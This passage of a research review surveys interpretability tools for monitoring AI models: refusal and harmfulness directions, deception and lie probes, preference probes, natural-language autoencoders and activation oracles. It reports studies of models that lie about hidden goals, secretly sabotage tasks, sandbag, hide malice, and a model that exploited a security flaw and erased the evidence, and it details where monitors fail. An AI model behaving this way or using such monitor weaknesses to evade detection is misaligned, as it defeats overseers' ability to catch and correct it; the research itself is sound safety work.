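Remorse might separate taking part in collusion from noticing it. An agent that catches others colluding has as much reason to represent misrepresentation as the colluders do, but less reason to represent regret. The experiment can't confirm this, because the honest agents had ordinary instructions and were not looking for collusion. Some of the words, such as "apologies", could also come from an agent about to write a polite reply.

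Word lists that work in one setting can also fail in another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a test of whether J-lens words could predict when a specially trained model would produce a marker connected with being evaluated. Anthropic's word list had a median score of 0.531 across four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is chance. A longer list scored 0.717 but was near chance on one of the sets.

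### Recognising harm and declining to help

Refusal is one response to harm that researchers can observe directly. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models use different internal signals to recognise a harmful request and to refuse it. A strong harmfulness signal therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is about to refuse.

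The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat models add a few formatting tokens after the user's message. For each position, they found the typical activation for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then took the requests the model had handled wrongly and checked which group their activations were closer to.

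| Request | At the end of the instruction, it tended to resemble | At the end of the prompt, it tended to resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Harmful requests | Accepted requests |
| Harmless, but refused | Harmless requests | Refused requests |

The activation at the end of the instruction therefore varied with whether the request was harmful, while the activation a few tokens later varied with whether the model was about to refuse. This is direct evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful and still accept it, or represent it as harmless and still refuse.

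Zhao and colleagues also computed a direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Adding either direction could make the model refuse a harmless request, so they needed a test that should separate their effects. They added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless requests and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore seems to change how the model judges the request, whereas the refusal direction mostly affects how it responds.

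"Refusal" may be too strong a word for that response. A reader commented on the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao replied that the direction may simply make the model produce words it has learned to use in refusals. The post also reports that harmfulness directions vary more across categories of risk than refusal directions do. A monitor that detects one kind of harmful request may therefore miss another.

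The later token is more useful to a monitor for predicting whether the model will help with a request. A model that detects harm should produce a strong harm reading at the end of the instruction whether it is about to refuse or comply. But even both readings together don't show intent, because a model may accept a harmful request by following instructions too readily, without treating the harm as a reason to comply.

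### Deception probes that react to the subject

Safety researchers have put more effort into probes for deception than into lists of words. Probes have the advantage that researchers can train them on examples of the exact distinction they care about, but examples that differ only in deception are hard to find.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on a model's activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave the model the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, and trained the probe to tell the two cases apart. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would use activations from before the model reached a true or false ending.

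The probe worked well on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test. Its AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive reply scores higher than a random honest one, was above 0.96. But it reacted to some honest replies, and follow-up work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes might be detecting topics related to deception.

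Performance also depended heavily on the kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same pair of instructions on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and it scored an average of 0.689 across ten datasets. On one set of lies told under pressure it scored 0.374, which is worse than chance, so the probe tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than the lies. Changing the instructions to mention dishonesty under pressure raised that score to 0.697. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the layer or the training facts did.

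Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, directly measured false positives from two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes for Llama 3.3 70B. They applied the probes to replies that were false or contained a deceptive line, but in which the model was not trying to fool the user, so any alarm was a mistake. In one reply, the model plays an actor rehearsing the part of a student who invents an excuse for late homework.

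| What the model was doing | Replies flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only", or reciting an actor's line | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% with one probe, 96% with the other |
| Speaking as an alien, or paraphrasing or translating a deceptive line | Below 36% |

The probes evidently don't distinguish a lie from a joke or a performance, but it is less clear what they do detect. They flagged actors' recitals far more often than translations, though both can contain a deceptive line. Deceptive content alone therefore can't explain the alarms, and the framing of the task seems to matter too. Gupta and colleagues chose these cases because they expected the probes to perform poorly on them, so the rates don't show how often a probe would raise a false alarm in ordinary use. They also caution that the results may not apply to other probes.

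Part of the problem may come from training, where a probe that learns to separate honest from deceptive instructions can succeed by detecting only the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes could still be used to identify which instruction the model had received when its replies contained no claim that could be true or false.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for other properties that probes might confuse with honesty. In one test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer broke the formatting rule ("(13)") and the false one followed it ("[11]"). A probe that had learned to detect whether a model was following instructions would rate the false answer as more honest. The other tests checked whether a probe was tracking how likely an answer was, or what a character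 in the prompt believed. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests.

The researchers then trained a simple linear probe on examples in which telling the truth sometimes meant breaking an instruction, and it passed all three tests. Better training examples can therefore fix at least the confusions that researchers test for.

Features for harm can also be active when nothing harmful is happening. The feature for institutional harm, for example, was active on many benign prompts. But the false-positive rates for deception probes can't be applied to harm features, because those probes target deception rather than harm.

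### High scores and useful alarms

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. If an honest agent takes 50 neutral turns to complete a task, the 2% threshold would produce about one false alarm per task.

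The agents in this experiment were versions of Google's Gemini, but the researchers took the activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts afterwards. The probe was therefore reading how GLM represented another model's misconduct, not Gemini's intentions, and it scored 0.979. Since a probe for falsification can perform very well by detecting falsification in a text, its score doesn't show that it would distinguish a model committing fraud from a model investigating it.

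### The same denial, true in one model and false in another

A stricter test is to keep the text the same and change only the model. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Telling FIBS* with two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having the same goal, and the denial was true for one and a lie for the other. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so an observer couldn't tell from the text which denial was false.

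A probe separated the two models' activations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold fixed in advance, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues had trained it mainly on a different kind of lie, in which a model contradicts something stated earlier in the conversation. Their dataset had 163,016 conversations, and the probe was a small transformer that could combine information from several layers and tokens. This is the best evidence here that activations can contain information that a list of concepts leaves out, because the activations showed which model was lying even though the subject was the same in both.

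The researchers trained their probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, which is a narrower target than intent and easier to label. To catch sabotage with such a probe, they add a question after each of an agent's actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They put the answer "No" into the agent's reply, read the probe, and compare the result with the reading for "Yes". On 14 scenarios in which some agents had instructions to carry out a secret task, this method had an AUROC of 0.987, slightly better than the best monitor that read only the agents' actions (0.977).

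The harm feature is active in both of the models looking for weak points in the chemical plant's safety plan. If someone asks whether they are working against the workers and both answer "No", only the saboteur is lying. A good lie probe could then tell them apart without determining whether each model treats harm as a reason for or against a plan.

This works only if the saboteur knows that the honest answer is "Yes". A model that regards its harmful action as justified, or as what the user really wanted, might answer "No" and believe it. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes two equally hostile models and reports that probes mostly flagged only the deceptive one.

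## Experiments that can recover the sign of a goal

A lie probe can show that a model's denial is a lie, but not whether the model counts harm for or against a plan. One way to test this is to keep the concept fixed, reverse the sign of the goal, and compare the activations. Another is to vary how much harm the model predicts and measure whether it becomes more or less likely to choose the plan. Researchers have also looked for directions in activation space that track a model's preferences, and have trained other models to describe activations in sentences.

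### Varying the concept and the sign separately

Researchers could give a model the same planning tasks under four instructions: seek harm, avoid harm, seek help and avoid help. Each concept appears with each sign, so they could separate the effect of the concept from the effect of the sign. The J-lens study of a model trained to cheat at coding couldn't do this, because it had no matching model trained to prevent cheating.

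All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose the instruction affects the activation in three ways:

- Topic adds 3 for harm and −3 for help.
- Sign adds 1 for seeking and −1 for avoiding.
- Disapproval adds 2 if the goal is bad (seeking harm or avoiding help) and −2 if it is good.

The researchers train three probes on these activations, then test them on a new and morally neutral concept, publicity.

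| Instruction | Probe for harm versus help | Probe for seeking versus avoiding, trained on harm only | Probe for seeking versus avoiding, trained on harm and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek harm | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Avoid harm | 3 | −5 | −1 |
| Seek help | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| Avoid help | −3 | 3 | −1 |
| Seek publicity (new) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid publicity (new) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The harm probe separates the concepts perfectly but gives the same score for seeking harm and avoiding it.

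The probe trained on the two harm instructions classifies them correctly but gets both help instructions backwards. The harm instructions differ by 2 in sign and by 4 in disapproval, so the probe's score is the sign plus twice the disapproval, and it mostly detects bad goals. Truth probes trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones in much the same way.

Training on both concepts fixes this. Subtracting the average of the two "avoid" activations from the average of the two "seek" activations cancels out topic and disapproval, leaving only the sign. The resulting probe also works on publicity, a neutral concept, but so does the probe trained on harm alone. Testing only on neutral concepts would not have revealed the harm-only probe's flaw, so the new concepts need to include both good and bad ones.

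A real model may have no shared direction for seeking. It could have one feature for refusing to help with weapons and an unrelated one for avoiding embarrassment. In that case, the probe would score near chance on new concepts, and researchers would need a separate test for each concept.

A probe trained to distinguish pursuit from avoidance could succeed by detecting the word "avoid". To rule this out, researchers can vary the wording ("prevent", "keep to a minimum") and read the activations while the model weighs its options, long after the instruction. A stronger experiment would create the goals through training, so that the prompt doesn't mention them. The labels should come from what the model chooses, because a model told to seek harm may refuse, and its activations would then be mislabeled as seeking harm.

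Even a good sign probe gives only one score, so it can't distinguish "avoid harm and seek help" from "seek harm and avoid help". Researchers would have to measure the sign separately for each concept, for example at each option the model considers.

### Changing what the model predicts

Another experiment raises the predicted harm $f$ of one plan and measures whether the model then chooses that plan more or less often. Because $V = wf$, raising $f$ changes the plan's value by $w$ times the increase, so the direction of the change in the model's choices shows the sign of $w$.

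Suppose the model chooses between two plans with probability

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

and that both plans start with a predicted harm of 0.5, so the model picks each half the time. The experimenter raises the predicted harm of plan A to 0.9. With $w = +1$, the model now picks A about 60% of the time, and with $w = -1$ about 40%. With $w = 0$ the choice stays at 50%, so the test also detects indifference. (These numbers are invented too.)

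The easiest way to change a prediction is to change the text, such as by adding that plan A would injure a worker. But the new sentence may also suggest that the user cares about injuries, and the model might respond to that. Editing the activations instead leaves the text unchanged. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a suitable edit that swaps the amounts of two word directions in an activation and leaves the rest unchanged. An experimenter could swap "safe" and "dangerous" where the model reads about plan A, provided those directions carry the model's prediction.

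Ordinary steering is a poor version of this test because adding a harm vector at every token doesn't mark which option is harmful, and it often makes the model produce text about harm whatever its goal is.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment with this weakness and another that largely avoids it. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models. One writes a short description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Researchers can therefore edit the description, rebuild an activation from each version, and steer with the difference between the two activations.

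In the weaker experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words too. Steering then made the model end on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. They point out that the edit may simply have promoted the word "mouse".

The other experiment comes closest to the test described above. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but almost always gave an even one with it. The researchers then edited the description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and added the resulting vector at a single token of the system prompt. Odd answers were more common than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. Since the edit changed only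 "reward" to "penalty", it probably did not promote odd numbers directly. The result suggests that reward counted in an option's favour.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading, in which the model responds to the edit much as it would to a prompt that penalised even numbers. On this reading, the edited state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards some output. A belief or a record of the instructions would reveal the sign of the goal, but a mere tendency towards an output would not. The edit could also have just made the reward harder to read, which would produce more odd answers because the user had asked for an odd number. Random vectors only partly control for this. A better control would start with a penalty on odd numbers and edit it into a reward.

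For harm, the most useful control would be to make the same edit in two models, one known to seek harm and one known to avoid it. Raising an option's predicted harm should make the first model choose it more often and the second choose it less often. If both choose it more often, the edit has probably changed the option's attractiveness rather than its predicted harm.

Tracing the connections between features could also recover the sign. A harm feature that lowers the score of "go ahead" would have a negative connection to it. However, maps of these connections usually describe a simplified copy of the model.

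### The mouse and the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) links a network's representation of an object to approaching that object. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a small image-processing network, not a language model, trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Its channels were grids of numbers laid out like the maze, and eleven of them tracked where the cheese was. When the researchers edited these channels to mark a different place, the mouse often went there instead.

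The edit changed the cheese location that the network represented, and the mouse moved towards the new location. A mouse that avoided cheese could have had the same eleven channels, but the same edit would have driven it away from that location. Looking at the channels without editing them could not have distinguished the two. In related work on the same network, researchers subtracted the difference between activations with and without cheese. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese rather than avoiding it, which is a reason to be careful about treating negative steering as the opposite goal.

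The edits gave only partial control, because the network represented the goal redundantly and had other goals. During training the cheese had always been near the top-right corner, and in new mazes the mouse sometimes went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Someone who tested only the training mazes would have concluded that the mouse's only goal was the cheese.

Language models are harder to test this way. In a maze, anyone can see whether an agent moves toward something or away from it. When a language model writes a safety plan, there is no such movement to observe, so researchers first have to find where the model represents each option and what outcome it predicts for each.

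### Directions that predict what a model will choose

A direction for preference would correspond to $V$ in the formula, which an observer could compare with the predicted harm to infer the sign.

The most thorough attempt is *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks and let the model choose which to complete. From many choices, they estimated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, which is higher the more often the model picks the task. They trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the activation at the end of the task's text. The probe's weights form the preference vector.

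On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual utility was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. With a whole topic left out of training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on another model's representation of the same text did worse, which suggests that the preference vector isn't just a summary of what the tasks are about.

They tested dislikes as well as likes by telling the model "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" and measuring how its choices and the probe's scores changed. For tasks about the named subject, the two changes had a correlation of about 0.95. In one version, which is close to the matched design with four instructions, the model was told either that it loved cheese and found maths tedious or the reverse, and the tasks included maths problems about cheese. Across 48 such conditions, the correlation was 0.88. The prompt didn't specify how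 to weigh the like against the dislike, so the probe's scores tracked how the model itself weighed them.

The comparison most relevant to safety used 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Gilg and colleagues put a reply that carried out the task into the conversation and read the preference probe at the end of the reply. Under the ordinary assistant persona, Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on average. Under a prompt that gave the model an evil persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher. A harm feature could have been active under both personas because the tasks were the same, but the difference in preference scores changed sign.

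The reversal was clear only in that setting. When they read the probe at the end of the user's message, or used Qwen, the evil persona shrank the difference towards zero without reversing it. In those cases, an observer looking for a positive score would have missed the evil persona.

#### Does the direction control choices?

Researchers steered Gemma's choice between two tasks by adding the preference vector to the tokens of one and subtracting it from those of the other. This could move the chance that the model chose the favoured task from about 1% to about 99%, while random vectors had no effect. Across six personas, the average swing was from about 5% to 95%, and steering could make the evil persona choose helpful tasks. A direction for value should behave this way, since more value makes an option more attractive to any persona. A direction for predicted harm should have opposite effects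 on the assistant and the evil persona.

The effect also depended on where they added the vector. In one set of prompts, a routine business request contained an ethical problem, such as an executive tipping off a friend about an unannounced takeover. Steering positively on the words describing the problem made the model less likely to mention it. Steering negatively on the matching words in a harmless version led the model to raise ethical objections in 49% of trials, compared with 2% when they steered on a neutral passage. The model therefore seems to attach value to particular things in the text, which an observer would need to tell "avoid harm and seek help" from its opposite.

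The same steering had almost no effect on choices in Qwen, and another study found similar limits. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction that reflects whether a model is on the right track and influences how confident it sounds and how often it backtracks. Raising an option's value in the user's text didn't make the model pick it more often. The study also tested aversion by training ten models to avoid a particular word. The avoided word was then the lowest-valued option in 27.3% of cases, up from 21.9%. This change is in the expected direction, but it is small given that the models were trained to avoid the word.

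#### What a low score means

Choices between pairs of tasks rank the tasks but don't show where liking ends and dislike begins. If a model always picks poetry over accounting, it may dislike accounting or just like poetry more. A low-ranked task can therefore be one the model opposes, is indifferent to or mildly likes. Letting the model decline both tasks would help, since it avoids any task it ranks below doing nothing.

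A high score is ambiguous too. Gilg and colleagues' probe also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and about 1.3 in Qwen. A high score while a model considers a harmful plan might therefore mean that the model favors the plan, or that it judges the plan's description to be correct. A model could also prefer a task without valuing its result. For example, it could prefer writing about explosives because the chemistry is interesting, while placing no value on anyone getting hurt.

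#### Changed personas and trained goals

The probe partly transfers to personas it wasn't trained on. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil persona's utilities. A probe that predicted only the assistant's preferences should have had a correlation of about −0.15, because that is the correlation between the two personas' utilities. This shows that the two personas share part of their representation of preference, but a correlation of 0.24 is far too weak for judging individual tasks.

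Goals that come from training are a harder test, and they matter more for safety because they don't appear in the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model reached a correlation of 0.25 for a version trained to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice, whose preferences had a correlation of −0.14 with the ordinary model's. In Qwen 3.5 122B, the probe didn't transfer between the ordinary assistant and a version trained to be a sadist. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may use one shared representation for all personas, while larger ones keep them more separate. If that is right, the method could become less reliable as models grow, and a monitor that trained its preference probe on a well-behaved assistant could miss a malicious model.

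### Models that describe activations in sentences

Unlike a list of concepts, a sentence can state whether a model is pursuing a concept or avoiding it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) describe how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview exploited a security flaw and then removed the evidence. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. A feature log might have contained "detection" without showing whether the model was trying to detect something or avoid being detected.

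An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained oracles on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden system prompt contained, whether a review was positive, whether a statement was true, and which words came next. The oracles could then find some secrets that other models had been trained to keep. On one such test, they found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In principle, someone could ask an oracle whether a model's goal is to cause harm or prevent it.

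There seems to be no published test of whether either kind of system preserves negation, such as a measurement of how often the description of an activation from "do not harm the workers" leaves out the "not". The reward experiment with Opus 4.6 shows that changing "rewarded" to "penalised" can produce an activation with different effects, but this concerns the half of an NLA that turns text into activations. It doesn't show that the other half would have written "penalised" when it should.

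An NLA's training rewards descriptions from which the second model can rebuild the activation, and a description can be good enough for this even if some of its claims are wrong. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced individual claims in an NLA's descriptions with false alternatives and measured how much worse the rebuilt activation became. It became detectably worse for only about 2% of specific claims. Dingeto notes that the test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Even so, training may do little to correct a description that has the right topic but the wrong polarity. However, Yoon and colleagues found that "not" moves activations in a fairly consistent direction, so leaving it out should make the rebuilt activation somewhat worse.

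*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a reader of the descriptions could pick out a true account of a conversation. The score was 0% for a reader given shuffled descriptions and 100% for a perfect reader. When the false accounts came from other conversations, readers scored 58–74% for a Qwen model. When they were close variants with one or two altered claims, a language model reading the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. The alterations introduced new content rather than adding or removing a "not", but a plan to cause harm and a plan to prevent it are also close variants on the same topic.

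Oracles have a similar problem. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, they could not reliably distinguish reasoning that deferred to a user's preference from reasoning that didn't when the text never mentioned the user. They were better at explaining why a model had changed its mind, but mostly by repeating nearby keywords. An oracle that relies on keywords would probably mention harm whether the model was pursuing it or avoiding it.

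#### Predicting what would change a choice

Whether a model pursues or avoids a concept is a fact about what it would do if its predictions were different. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether internal readings help answer such counterfactual questions. In one example, Gemma misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the function's inputs were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. The agent's predictions were no better with access to an activation oracle, an NLA or SAE features than from reading the conversation alone.

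The readings usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The NLA's text explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. For a goal, the equivalent would be a description that mentions harm and the chosen plan, but not whether the harm was a reason for choosing it.

An NLA's description may leave out information that the activation contains. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then reran them without the hint to determine whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could tell the two cases apart from the activations, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. Better tools for describing activations might recover some of the missing information. Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA activations from several layers and rewarded true claims near the end of its training. This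 improved most of its scores, but it got no better at telling whether a misleading hint had influenced an answer.

These failures involve everyday quirks and planted hints, and the systems are better at exposing a strong, unusual goal. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with an NLA found the cause of its misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools. But the model's preoccupation with reward models was so unusual that the topic alone was a clue, so the audit didn't test whether an NLA can recover the sign of a goal.

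A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could take activations from the four instructions to seek or avoid harm and help, have an NLA describe them, and ask a reader who sees only the descriptions to guess the instruction. If the reader gets the concept right but the sign wrong, the descriptions, like a list of features, identify the concept without showing whether the model is pursuing or avoiding it. Researchers could then repeat the test on models that acquired the four goals in training, using prompts that mention none of them. An NLA that passed only the first version might just be repeating the prompt.
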